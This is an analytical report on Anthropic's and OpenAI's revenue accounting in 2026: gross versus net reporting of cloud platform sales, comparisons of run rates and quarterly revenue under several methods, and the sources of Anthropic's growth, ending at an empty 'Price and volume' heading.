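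Counting cloud sales net of platform fees would raise Anthropic's actual operating margin only slightly. Rijo gives an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter of 2026, or 8.4% of the $11.555 billion in filed revenue. If platform fees took the same share of each cloud sale as in 2025, the margin on net revenue would be about 9.1%.

Gross reporting can also hide a change in how customers buy. If a company that spends $10 million a year directly with Anthropic moves its account to Amazon's cloud, Anthropic still reports $10 million in revenue, although it now pays Amazon about $1.6 million. Under net reporting, its revenue from that customer would fall to about $8.4 million.

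### Principal and agent

The US accounting standard for revenue, ASC 606, sets the method according to whether a company controls the service before it reaches the customer. A company that does is the principal and reports gross, counting the full price as revenue. A company that only arranges for another to provide the service is an agent and counts only its commission. For example, when a hotel sells a $200 room through a booking site, the hotel is normally the principal. It counts $200 as revenue and the site's $30 commission as an expense, while the site counts only the $30 as revenue.

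Control is harder to establish for a service than for a chair in a warehouse, because customers use the service at the moment the seller produces it. The standard lists three signs of control:

- **Responsibility:** the company has to make the service work and answers to the customer if it doesn't.
- **Inventory risk:** the company loses money if it has bought, or promised to buy, something that no customer then wants.
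- **Pricing:** the company decides what the customer pays.

A company doesn't need a particular number of these to be the principal. Its accountants have to use judgment in weighing them against the terms of the contract. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor who writes the newsletter The Dig, told Axios that the question is which company really controls the relationship with the client and has final responsibility for delivering the product.

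### Anthropic's case for gross reporting

According to 龙, Anthropic argued in the draft that it is the principal because it sets the prices and delivers the service. Those are two of the three signs of a principal, and other passages in the draft support the argument. Anthropic warned investors that the cloud providers can see its prices and commercial terms, which would hardly be a risk if the providers set the prices. It also said it contracts directly with customers whose payments the platforms collect. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of that. A platform can collect payments without being the principal, as a booking site does when it takes payment for a hotel.

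Inventory risk is harder to apply, since Anthropic doesn't produce Claude's answers before selling them. The nearest equivalent is its commitment to pay for computing capacity even if customers stop using Claude. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had $54.6 billion of such commitments that it couldn't cancel. But it made them for its whole business, so they are weaker evidence about any particular sale through a platform.

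The case against gross reporting is that the customer may be buying from Amazon rather than Anthropic. A bank that already uses Amazon's cloud can add Claude to its existing account, pay for it on the same monthly bill and have the model run on Amazon's computers. If the contract makes Amazon responsible for the service, Amazon is the principal and Anthropic is its supplier, so Anthropic's revenue from the sale would be the $84 that Amazon pays it. Owning the computers doesn't by itself make Amazon the principal, because Anthropic also rents servers from the cloud companies to serve customers who buy directly. Which company is the principal depends on what each contract requires each company to do.

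There is also an economic argument for gross reporting, which is that the distribution fee is a selling cost. In the draft, Anthropic described the platforms as a way to reach their existing customers through sales networks that it would be hard to match directly. If Anthropic hired its own salespeople and they cost $16 for every $100 they sold, it would still report revenue of $100. Anthropic might therefore consider gross reporting natural, although the test under ASC 606 is control, not what the fee pays for.

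### OpenAI's sales through Microsoft Azure

OpenAI takes the opposite approach to sales of its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, which summarizes reporting by The Information, says that OpenAI treats Microsoft as the primary provider and counts only its 20% cut as revenue. Semafor gives the same split, citing people familiar with the matter. This treatment is correct if Microsoft sets the price, runs the service and has to fix it when it fails, because OpenAI's share is then like a royalty on Microsoft's sales.

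The split is very different from Anthropic's, so a change of method would affect the two companies unequally.

| A $100 sale through a cloud platform | Gross revenue | Net revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at the 2025 average fee | $100 | $84 |
| OpenAI, through Azure | $100 | $20 |

Switching to net reporting would cut Anthropic's revenue from these sales by about a sixth, while switching to gross reporting would make OpenAI's revenue from Azure sales five times as large. How the companies divide the money often reflects how they divide the work, though it isn't one of the signs of control. A company that keeps $84 of each $100 in sales looks more like a seller paying a commission than one that keeps $20 does.

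OpenAI reports some of its revenue gross and some net, so Evans's description in June of Anthropic's revenue as gross and OpenAI's as net is also too simple. When a customer buys $100 of OpenAI's models from Azure, OpenAI counts $20 and Microsoft keeps the rest. But there is a second 20% arrangement. According to The Decoder, OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue and reports the amount before that payment. OpenAI therefore counts the full $100 from a subscription it sells directly, even though it owes Microsoft $20.

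Both companies' methods can be correct. McKenna told Axios that two companies "with the same business model come to a different conclusion" because their contracts differ and they make different arguments to the SEC. Lucas Ward, who runs the financial verification platform Oath, called accounting "more of an art than a science". Patience (2026), an analyst at the research firm Futurum, also considered both positions defensible in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. OpenAI has told investors and employees that Anthropic's method inflates its revenue by billions of dollars. The complaint can be a fair objection to comparing the two totals even if Anthropic has followed the rules.

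### How much revenue net reporting would remove

The platforms' share of Anthropic's sales rose quickly. In the table below, the shares for 2023 to 2025 come from the confidential draft and cover Amazon and Google. The share for the first half of 2026 also includes Microsoft and comes from the public S-1, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). The dollar amounts in the last column, except for 2025, are this report's estimates from the rounded shares.

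| Period | Filed revenue | Platforms' share | Sales through platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | $5 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | $124 million |
| 2025 | $4,585 million | 47% | $2,160 million |
| January to June 2026 | $16,286 million | 48% | $7,800 million |

Between 2024 and 2025, sales through the platforms grew about 17-fold, while Anthropic's other sales grew about ninefold. The share of revenue subject to a fee therefore rose, then leveled off in 2026.

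Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about $351 million in distribution fees for 2025. The effect of net reporting follows in three steps:

- $351 million ÷ $2,160 million = about 16 cents for each dollar of cloud sales.
- $351 million ÷ $4,585 million = 7.7% of all revenue.
- $4,585 million − $351 million = $4,234 million in net revenue.

Multiplying the rounded figures, 47% by 16%, gives 7.5%. The small difference is only rounding.

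An earlier report supports the total for 2025. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029* (2026) cites The Information's analysis of Anthropic's forecasts, which put the cloud companies' cut at around $360 million for that year. But the same analysis gives only $1.3 million for 2024. That is about 1% of the year's platform sales, whereas a 16% fee would have come to about $20 million. The platforms may have charged much less at first, or the $1.3 million may leave out some of the fees. Either way, applying the 2025 rate to earlier years would be unwise.

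Applying it to 2026 is more reasonable, though still an assumption. With 48% of sales going through platforms, the fees would be 7.8% of revenue, or about $1.3 billion for the first half. That would leave $15 billion of the $16.3 billion in Anthropic's filing. The forecasts PYMNTS cited put the platforms' cut at $1.9 billion for all of 2026. The fees would have reached two thirds of that by the end of June, which is plausible because the forecasts predate that spring's surge in sales.

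### The 6–10% estimate and the $30 billion

In September, a source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that switching to net reporting would reduce the company's revenue by about 6–10%. The estimate of 7.8% is close to the middle of that range. The source didn't explain the range, but if 48% of sales go through platforms, a 6% reduction means an average fee of $12.50 on a $100 sale, and a 10% reduction means about $21. The next table applies these fees, and the $25 fee from the earlier example, to the April run rate.

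| Fee on a $100 cloud sale | Share of revenue removed | Net run rate |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 6% | $28.2 billion |
| $16 | 7.8% | $27.7 billion |
| $21 | 10% | $27.0 billion |
| $25 | 12% | $26.4 billion |

So the best estimate of Anthropic's net run rate on April 6 is about $27.7 billion. To pass $30 billion on a net basis, it would have needed a gross run rate of about $32.5 billion. At the earlier average growth of 1.25% a day, Anthropic would have reached that level about a week later, so cloud accounting made only a small difference to the date of the announcement.

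Reporting cloud sales gross rather than net made almost no difference to the growth that Anthropic reported. The platforms had nearly the same share of sales in 2025 and in early 2026, so net reporting would lower both the $9 billion starting point and the $30 billion figure by about the same percentage. The run rate would have risen from roughly $8.3 billion to $27.7 billion, which is still an increase by a factor of about 3.3.

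Patience advised investors to work from net revenue. That is sensible for comparing Anthropic with companies that report net, or for estimating how much money it has left to pay its staff and suppliers. The gross figure is more useful for measuring demand, because it shows what customers spend on Claude. If a bank buys $100 of tokens through Amazon, the gross figure includes the full $100, including any share Amazon keeps.

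### What the SEC's letters could add

Patience expected the SEC to look closely at whether Anthropic was the principal or the agent. When SEC staff review a registration, they send the company written questions, called comment letters, and the company replies in writing. Anthropic's replies should explain its accounting in more detail than a prospectus normally does.

The SEC (2011) announced that, from 2012, its staff would release these letters to the public no earlier than 20 business days after completing a review. For a company registering shares, the 20 days run from the end of the review or from the day the registration takes effect, according to *The SEC Filing Review Process*, a guide by the accounting firm PwC. Anthropic (2026) announced that its registration took effect on November 18, 2026. The earliest release date, counted from that day and allowing for Thanksgiving, is about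 December 17.

*Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) pointed out on the day of the filing that the public S-1 still counts cloud sales gross. If the SEC had made Anthropic switch to net reporting after the June draft, 2025 revenue would have fallen to about $4.2 billion in the public filing, but it stayed the same. The SEC staff evidently didn't force a change, but the filing doesn't show how hard they pressed Anthropic on the point.

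Anthropic may have different contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so it could be the principal on one platform and a supplier on another. The most useful details in the letters would be which company must restore the service after a failure on each platform, which one can offer a customer a discount, and whether the fee is the same on all three.

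## Judging whether Anthropic had passed OpenAI

On April 6, 2026, Anthropic was very likely ahead of OpenAI in revenue after platform fees. It was probably still behind in total customer spending on its models, because OpenAI's revenue excludes most of the value of its sales through Microsoft. Whether that day's headlines were right therefore depends on how cloud sales are counted. Under all five methods compared below, OpenAI had more revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and Anthropic had more in the second.

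### OpenAI's revenue in the same weeks

Reporters compared Anthropic's run rate for early April with older figures for OpenAI. OpenAI's run rate was $21.4 billion at the end of 2025, according to *OpenAI's annual revenue exceeds 25 billion dollars, Anthropic closing the gap*, and it passed $25 billion at the end of February, according to The Information. On March 31, OpenAI wrote that it was making $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. This lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that sales fell in March, because $2 billion is a round number and OpenAI may have meant an average month of the quarter.

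None of these figures covers the four weeks to April 6, but OpenAI's quarterly revenue, which leaked later, allows an estimate. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* takes its first-quarter figure from documents that OpenAI shared with shareholders. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (2026) gives $6.7 billion for the second quarter, citing The Wall Street Journal. If sales rose in a straight line from the middle of one quarter to the middle of the next, the calculation is:

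- First quarter: $5.7 billion ÷ 90 days = $63 million a day.
- Second quarter: $6.7 billion ÷ 91 days = $74 million a day.
- Four weeks to April 6, whose middle is 41% of the way between the two: about $67.5 million a day, or $24.6 billion a year.

The estimate falls between the $24 billion and the $25 billion, so either is a fair figure for OpenAI in early April.

The February figure was probably a little high as a guide to the whole quarter, because first-quarter revenue works out to an average run rate of only $23 billion. The peak final week, which annualizes to about $30 billion, raised the February figure. If the four weeks together annualize to $25 billion, the other three averaged about $23.3 billion, close to the average for the quarter.

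### What reporters concluded in April

In the week of the announcement, The Information wrote that Anthropic had likely passed OpenAI, even after accounting for some differences in how the two companies count cloud sales.

Hyunsoo Rim of Sherwood News, a financial news site, was more cautious in *Anthropic’s revenue run rate just topped $30 billion*, calling Anthropic ahead "depending on how you count" and noting that it might pay cloud providers $1.9 billion in 2026. But subtracting all of that from the run rate still leaves $28.1 billion, well above OpenAI's figure. Platform fees would have had to average about 38% of each cloud sale to eliminate Anthropic's lead. The ranking can change only if a reader also adds what OpenAI leaves out of its own figure.

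The news site Semafor did that and reached the opposite conclusion. On April 10, *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it* (Albergotti, 2026) cited a person familiar with the numbers who said that reporting gross would add up to $8 billion to OpenAI's run rate. OpenAI counts only its 20% cut of Azure sales, so adding $8 billion would mean that customers were spending $10 billion a year there. OpenAI's gross run rate would then have been as high as $32 billion or $33 billion.

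The $8 billion addition is plausible because it is about a third of OpenAI's April run rate, and OpenAI's own conversion for investors in the fall added 40%. But the figure comes from one unnamed source and is an upper limit. If the actual addition was less than about $5 billion, Anthropic would have been ahead on a gross basis too.

Albergotti also warned that leaked revenue figures rarely match what companies report once they go public. Anthropic's run rates fit its filed revenue closely. OpenAI's figures haven't been checked the same way because the company has delayed its listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

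### Five ways to compare the run rates

The table compares the two companies on April 6. The converted figures are estimates based on 48% of Anthropic's sales going through cloud platforms, as in the first half of 2026.

| What counts as revenue | Anthropic | OpenAI | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company's own method | $30 billion | $24–25 billion | Anthropic |
| The full price of platform sales | $30 billion | up to $33 billion | Probably OpenAI |
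| Revenue after platform fees | $27.7 billion | $24–25 billion | Anthropic |
| Revenue after platform fees and Microsoft's 20% share of OpenAI's revenue | $27.7 billion | $19–20 billion | Anthropic |
| Direct sales plus 20% of platform sales | $18.5 billion | $24–25 billion | OpenAI |

Revenue before platform fees is the best measure of demand, while revenue after fees is better for comparing the companies as businesses. Anthropic's lead after fees, about $3 billion, is fairly secure. Even if its run rate before fees was only $27.7 billion, the lowest figure that fits its filed revenue, its run rate after fees would have been about $25.5 billion, still slightly more than OpenAI's.

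Microsoft's 20% share doesn't reduce OpenAI's sales, so subtracting it makes OpenAI look smaller than it is. OpenAI owes the share even on direct sales, which makes it more like a cost of the partnership than a sales commission. The payment does matter to an investor working out how much money OpenAI has left.

The last method treats Anthropic as if it had OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. About $14.4 billion of Anthropic's $30 billion came through platforms. Counting 20% of that gives $2.9 billion, and adding direct sales of $15.6 billion brings the total to $18.5 billion. This is a useful stress test but not a fair comparison, because at the 2025 fee rate Anthropic would have received about $12 billion of the platform sales, roughly $9 billion a year more than the method counts.

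The Information and Semafor could therefore both have been right. Anthropic had passed OpenAI in revenue after fees, while OpenAI's customers were probably still spending more than Anthropic's.

### The $8 billion in OpenAI's memo

On April 12, OpenAI's new revenue chief, Denise Dresser, attacked Anthropic's accounting in an internal memo. Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026) quoted her as calling Anthropic's run rate "inflated" and accusing the company of making its "revenue look bigger than it is". Fortune (2026) reported that she put the overstatement at about $8 billion. If she was right, Anthropic's run rate was about $22 billion, which was less than OpenAI's.

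Dresser was right that Anthropic's figure includes money that the platforms keep, but $8 billion is far too high. Fees of that size would be 56% of the $14.4 billion that Anthropic was selling through platforms, while the average fee in 2025 was 16%. At that rate, the fees would have been only $4.8 billion even if customers had bought all $30 billion through platforms.

A better estimate of the overstatement is $2.3 billion. Few outsiders could have known this in April, because the fee rate became public only in September. The rate may have changed in 2026, but it would have had to more than triple for Dresser to be right.

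Albergotti had published the same $8 billion figure two days earlier, but with a different meaning. In his article, it is revenue that OpenAI doesn't count, while in Dresser's memo it is revenue that Anthropic shouldn't count. The two are easy to confuse because either adjustment turns OpenAI's deficit of $5 billion or $6 billion into a lead of $2 billion or $3 billion. Both figures may come from the same calculation inside OpenAI, though no public source confirms this.

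Dresser could also have reached $8 billion by wrongly applying OpenAI's terms to Anthropic. If a third of Anthropic's sales went through platforms that kept 80%, as Microsoft does, the platforms would keep $8 billion of the $30 billion.

Anthropic had no immediate comment on the memo when Axios reported it. According to 龙, it later responded to OpenAI's criticism by saying it follows established accounting standards.

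Dresser also wrote in the memo that the Microsoft partnership had limited OpenAI's ability to reach businesses, many of which use Amazon's platform, and called demand through Amazon "frankly staggering". If OpenAI is the principal under its contract with Amazon, it will have to count those sales gross, which would make more of its revenue directly comparable with Anthropic's.

### Comparing whole quarters

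Quarterly revenue is a better test than run rates because it covers the same three months for both companies. The next table applies the five methods to quarterly revenue, in billions of dollars. It uses the same platform share and fee for Anthropic in both quarters and raises OpenAI's revenue by a third to estimate the full price of its platform sales.

| What counts as revenue | Anthropic, Jan–Mar | OpenAI, Jan–Mar | Anthropic, Apr–Jun | OpenAI, Apr–Jun |
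|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own method | 4.7 | 5.7 | 11.6 | 6.7 |
| Full price | 4.7 | 7.6 | 11.6 | 8.9 |
| After platform fees | 4.4 | 5.7 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| Also after Microsoft's 20% | 4.4 | 4.6 | 10.7 | 5.4 |
| Direct sales plus 20% of platform sales | 2.9 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 6.7 |

OpenAI is ahead in every row for the first quarter, and Anthropic is ahead in every row for the second. Most of the leads are large enough that errors in the assumptions would not reverse them. For example, adding the 40% that OpenAI's later figures suggest would bring its second-quarter revenue at full price to $9.4 billion, still more than $2 billion below Anthropic's.

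OpenAI led by only about $200 million in the first quarter after Microsoft's share is deducted. Anthropic led by only about $400 million in the second quarter on the method least favorable to it, and it would have been behind if platforms had supplied more than about 52% of its sales. Platforms supplied an average of 48% over the half-year, so a share above 52% in the second quarter is possible but unlikely.

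Run rates can narrow down when Anthropic passed OpenAI. Anthropic's rose from $19 billion at the end of February to $30 billion on April 6 and $47 billion in late May. If it grew by a steady percentage each day between those dates, while OpenAI's rose slowly from about $24 billion in March to between $26 billion and $27 billion in late May, Anthropic moved ahead at these times:

- **After platform fees and Microsoft's 20% share:** around March 9
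- **On each company's own method:** around March 20
- **After platform fees:** in the last week of March
- **At full price:** in mid-April
- **Counting 20% of platform sales:** in the second half of May

The last date could be a couple of weeks too early. The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned* compared run rates of nearly $45 billion for Anthropic and roughly $30 billion for OpenAI. Counting only 20% of platform sales reduces Anthropic's figure to $27.7 billion. OpenAI would still have been ahead at that point, and Anthropic would have passed it around the beginning of June.

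By the companies' own figures, Anthropic had passed OpenAI about two weeks before news outlets reported it. Measured by customer spending, Anthropic probably took the lead about a week after those reports. By early June, all five methods put Anthropic ahead.

### The $70 billion that was really $50 billion

In the fall, the same accounting difference caused confusion about OpenAI's revenue. On September 29, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that OpenAI's run rate was nearing $70 billion, above the $65 billion that Anthropic had reached in July. Nine days later, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, Mills (2026) explained that the run rate was $50 billion by OpenAI's usual method. OpenAI had given investors the higher figure to make its revenue more comparable with Anthropic's.

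OpenAI had accused Anthropic of inflating its revenue by reporting it gross, and was now using a gross figure itself. This may be consistent, since investors had asked for the comparison and OpenAI didn't change its accounts. But news reports had presented the $70 billion as OpenAI's ordinary run rate, which made it look as though OpenAI had passed Anthropic's last reported figure without changing how it counted revenue.

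The $70 billion also provides a check on the second quarter. Mills's sources said that the run rate had grown more than 70% since the beginning of July. If they were comparing gross figures, OpenAI's gross run rate was at most about $41 billion at the start of July. Anthropic had announced $47 billion in May, so it would have been ahead on a gross basis by the end of the second quarter, as the table also suggests.

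Outsiders still couldn't convert the figures exactly. Investors who tried to put both companies on the same basis concluded they didn't have enough information, according to 董's *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. Technology shares fell on October 8, partly because investors' conversions had produced lower estimates for OpenAI. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, said either method is acceptable in principle if a company uses it consistently. Consistency is enough for following one company over time, but comparing two companies also requires their platform sales and fees.

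Anthropic was also ahead on all five methods in the third quarter, though OpenAI was catching up. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports revenue of $10 billion for OpenAI and $16.96 billion for Anthropic. At full price, with the 40% addition, OpenAI's revenue would be about $14 billion. On the harshest method, Anthropic's revenue would fall to about $10.4 billion, slightly more than OpenAI's $10 billion.

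By that last method, OpenAI had probably regained the lead within the quarter. Its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of September. Anthropic's was $81 billion a month later, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), but counting only 20% of its platform sales would reduce that to just under $50 billion. This doesn't undermine the finding for the spring.

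### Epoch AI's forecast

Before the April announcement, the research group Epoch AI had used the companies' past growth to estimate when Anthropic would overtake OpenAI. It fitted a steady growth rate to each company's reported run rates, starting when that company reached $1 billion. Anthropic was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI about 3.4-fold. If both trends continued, Anthropic would pass OpenAI in August 2026 at a run rate of about $43 billion, with a 90% interval for the date of February 2026 to April 2027.

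Epoch AI also found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed to about sevenfold a year since July 2025. On that trend, Anthropic would have caught up with OpenAI in December. According to press reports that Epoch AI cited, both companies expected even slower growth, with OpenAI budgeting for about 2.2-fold growth in 2026 and Anthropic projecting fourfold or less. Epoch AI warned that growth this fast often slows and that its intervals reflected only statistical noise in the data.

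Judging by run rates, Anthropic passed OpenAI in March or April under every method except the harshest. That is within the forecast's 90% interval but four or five months before its central estimate. The forecast was too low for Anthropic and too high for OpenAI. If each company had followed its trend from its run rate at the end of 2025, Anthropic would have reached about $16.5 billion by April 6 and OpenAI about $29.5 billion. Instead, Anthropic announced $30 billion, and OpenAI was at about $24.6 billion.

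By August, OpenAI was close to the forecast again. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a follow-up from Epoch AI, put OpenAI's run rate at over $40 billion, not far below the $43 billion at which the two companies' trends were forecast to meet. The forecast was much too low for Anthropic, which had reached $65 billion by the end of July, about 50% more than the forecast $43 billion.

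Anthropic grew much faster than Epoch AI had forecast, so differences in accounting had less effect on when it passed OpenAI. Raising OpenAI's revenue by a third, to estimate its full platform sales, delays the crossover by about four weeks at the actual growth rates, compared with about three months at the rates Epoch AI used.

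## Finding where the growth from $1 billion to $30 billion came from

Anthropic's revenue exceeded Epoch AI's forecast because its growth sped up sharply around the start of 2026. The company added about $29 billion to its run rate between January 2025 and April 6, 2026, including $21 billion in the last 96 days. About four fifths of the increase probably came from usage-based sales, and the growth extended well beyond the largest customers. It is harder to tell how much came from software development, or how much came from new customers rather than existing ones spending more.

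### The run rates in order

When it announced a funding round in September 2025, Anthropic gave a run rate of about $1 billion for the beginning of that year and over $5 billion by August. The table adds the later figures. For each interval, it shows the growth factor and the doubling time, which is how long the run rate would take to double at that pace:

doubling time = days in the interval × ln 2 ÷ ln (growth factor)

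| Date | Run rate | Who gave the figure | Growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of January 2025 | about $1 billion | Anthropic | – | – |
| End of July 2025 | over $5 billion | Anthropic | 5.0 | 91 days |
| Mid-October 2025 | nearly $7 billion | Reuters, citing Anthropic | 1.4 | 157 days |
| December 31, 2025 | about $9 billion | Anthropic | 1.3 | 212 days |
| February 12, 2026 | $14 billion | Anthropic | 1.6 | 67 days |
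| February 28, 2026 | $19 billion | Bloomberg, later confirmed by Amodei | 1.4 | 36 days |
| April 6, 2026 | over $30 billion | Anthropic | 1.6 | 56 days |

The last three doubling times look erratic mainly because the figures are rounded and the intervals are short. Amodei said Anthropic added $6 billion in February, which implies a run rate of about $13 billion at the end of January. With that figure in place of the one for February 12, the doubling time is 58 days in January, 51 in February and 56 from the end of February to April 6. The pace of growth changed once, around New Year, and was nearly steady after that.

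A quiet Christmas could have exaggerated that break. If the run rate at the end of December would have been $10.2 billion without the holiday, the doubling time was about 142 days in late 2025 and 89 days in January. Filed revenue is a better guide because one slow week has less effect on a whole quarter. Rolfes told Lauricella that revenue in the second quarter of 2025 was $787 million, which leaves $376 million for the first.

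| Quarter | Filed revenue | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $376 million | – |
| April to June 2025 | $787 million | 2.1 |
| July to September 2025 | $1,382 million | 1.8 |
| October to December 2025 | $2,040 million | 1.5 |
| January to March 2026 | $4,731 million | 2.3 |

Growth slowed in each quarter of 2025, then rebounded to a faster pace than at the start of that year, even though the run rate was by then more than five times as large. Fast-growing companies usually slow down as they get bigger, so the rebound needs explaining more than the growth of early 2025 does.

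A much larger growth figure also circulated that spring. Fortune (2026) wrote in June that Anthropic had made headlines for an 80-fold increase in annualized revenue, but the run rate grew only thirtyfold from January 2025 to April 2026. The 80-fold figure probably comes from compounding a single quarter's growth over a year, since a run rate that triples every quarter grows 81-fold in a year.

### What Anthropic had expected

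In October 2025, Reuters reported that Anthropic was aiming for a run rate of $20 billion at the end of 2026, or $26 billion in its best case. If growth was steady after February, the run rate passed $20 billion around March 4 and $26 billion around March 25, nine months earlier than in the best case.

Anthropic's later projections were also too low. Epoch AI cited press reports that the company expected to grow fourfold or less in 2026. If that meant revenue for the year, Anthropic expected at most $18.3 billion, but it took in $16.3 billion by the end of June. Even the second-quarter projection that Kwok used in late May, nearly $11 billion, was below the $11.6 billion that Anthropic reported in its filing.

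Even a company that gives investors cautious projections, to avoid the embarrassment of missing them, is unlikely to choose a best case that it expects to beat by nine months. Anthropic could see its customers' daily use in October and evidently found no sign there of the coming jump. The cause was therefore either something new or something that had not yet affected customers' spending.

### Usage and subscriptions

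In 2025, usage-based sales were about $3.8 billion and subscriptions were $789 million, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic“云计算大厂依赖症”* (2026), a Chinese report on the leaked draft S-1. Usage made up 83% of revenue that year and about 80% in the first half of 2026.

In 2025, Anthropic took in an average of $1.9 billion from usage and $0.4 billion from subscriptions per half-year. In the first half of 2026, it took in $13.1 billion from usage and up to $3.2 billion from everything else. Usage therefore accounted for about 80% of the increase, although subscriptions grew slightly faster from their small base. The two documents may divide the categories slightly differently, but a small difference would not change the result much.

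Both types of sales multiplied, so the growth did not come from customers switching from one way of paying to the other. In the draft, Anthropic said it expected usage to provide the vast majority of its revenue for the foreseeable future.

### Claude Code

Claude Code is the only product for which Anthropic published a series of run rates. The company released it as a research preview in February 2025.

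| Date | Claude Code | Whole company | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | over $0.5 billion | over $5 billion | about 10% |
| November 2025 | $1 billion | about $8 billion (estimate) | about 13% |
| February 12, 2026 | over $2.5 billion | $14 billion | about 18% |

In February, Anthropic said that Claude Code's run rate had more than doubled since the beginning of the year. It had therefore risen by roughly $1.3 billion in six weeks, about a quarter of the whole company's $5 billion increase.

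There is no April figure for Claude Code's run rate, so its part in the last $16 billion of growth is unknown. If its share of the total stayed at 18%, its run rate was $5.4 billion on April 6. If its run rate kept doubling every 43 days, it was $5.9 billion. Under either estimate, about four fifths of the $30 billion came from outside Claude Code.

Coding could still be a major source of revenue. Anthropic also earns money from it when software companies connect their own programming tools to Claude through the API, and those sales don't count as Claude Code revenue. No public figure covers all the coding done with Claude.

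Office work probably contributed less. Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent that reads files and operates other programs, as a research preview in January 2026, just as growth sped up. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, quotes the S-1 as saying its adoption "outpaced the adoption Claude Code achieved at the equivalent point". But according to the filing, business users who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average. At that rate, it takes more than 1.1 million of them to produce $1 billion a year.

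### What the million-dollar customers add

Anthropic said in February that the number of businesses spending over $1 million on an annualized basis had grown from a dozen to more than 500 in two years. By April it had passed 1,000. Multiplying the count by $1 million gives only a minimum for what these customers spend together, and figures published in the fall show that the real total can be much higher.

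According to Rijo, 11,900 customers were spending over $100,000 a year. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports that nearly 2,000 paid at least $1 million and 250 at least $10 million. If each customer paid only the minimum for its group, the total is:

- 250 customers at $10 million = $2.5 billion
- 1,750 customers at $1 million = $1.75 billion
- 9,900 customers at $100,000 = $0.99 billion

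That comes to $5.2 billion a year from 11,900 customers. The five largest customers spent about $8.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Readers who knew only the customer counts would have missed most of this spending, because the counts set no upper limit on how much each customer spends.

The doubling in customers spending over $1 million, from 500 to 1,000 in 53 days, is also weak evidence of new business. A customer enters the count when its spending passes $1 million, even if it has been buying from Anthropic for years. In the fall, about six times as many customers spent over $100,000 as over $1 million. If spending was spread the same way in February, about 400 customers were spending between $467,000 and $1 million. Anthropic's run rate then grew by a factor of 2.14. If every customer's spending had grown by that factor, those 400 would have passed $1 million, and the count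 would have reached about 900 without any new customers.

### New customers and larger bills

Investors measure growth from existing customers with net revenue retention, which is what last year's customers spend now as a percentage of what they spent then. In June, PitchBook (2026) gave a conservative estimate of 140% for Anthropic and an upper bound of 170%, pending the S-1.

Those retention rates are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's run rates. If Anthropic kept growing at its early 2025 pace, its run rate in April 2025 was about $2 billion. With retention of 140% to 170%, the same customers would have accounted for about $3 billion to $3.5 billion of the run rate in April 2026. Customers who joined during those twelve months would have supplied nearly 90% of the $30 billion. That would be extraordinary for a company that already had many large accounts, so PitchBook's estimate was almost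 certainly too low.

Anthropic was also gaining new customers. Axios reported, from Ramp's data, that in April Anthropic passed OpenAI in the number of business customers for the first time. Ramp's data covers only companies that use its cards and software, and the comparison counts a start-up the same as a bank. The data supports the view that Claude was spreading to more businesses, but it can't show how much they added to sales.

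Large companies still had plenty of room to spend more. Fried reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, paid Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and that Anthropic accounted for less than 0.1% of these customers' total expenses in the third quarter. The analyst Ben Bajarin took this as a sign that "we are so early". The low share could also mean that many of these companies were still trying Claude out and could stop without much disruption.

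### How far sales depended on a few customers

Two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, about $550 million each or $1.1 billion together, as 龙 reports from the leaked draft. Anthropic depended more on its top two customers earlier in the year. 程 (2026), in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, cites a report by The Information that the top two brought in about $1.2 billion when the company's run rate was about $4 billion, a share of around 30%. The $1.2 billion must be an annualized figure, since Anthropic's revenue from all customers was less than that in the first half of 2025.

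Some investors guessed that the two customers were Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. 程 notes that the guess is unconfirmed but plausible, because both products run partly on Claude. If the guess is right, these two customers and Claude Code supplied roughly 40% of Anthropic's sales in the middle of 2025, nearly all of it for coding. Both products also offer rivals' models, so they could shift work away from Claude if it became too expensive or fell behind.

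Revenue was less concentrated in 2026. Fried puts the five largest customers at about 25% of revenue for the first nine months, barely more than the share the two largest supplied in 2025. The other customers spent about $25 billion in those nine months, about seven times the $3.5 billion that customers outside the top two spent in all of 2025.

The S-1 attributes 5% to 7% of revenue in those nine months to customers who violated Anthropic's policies or terms of service. Some outside experts believe that much of this revenue came from distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. If the share was the same in early April, such customers accounted for $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion of the $30 billion run rate.

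### Price and volume

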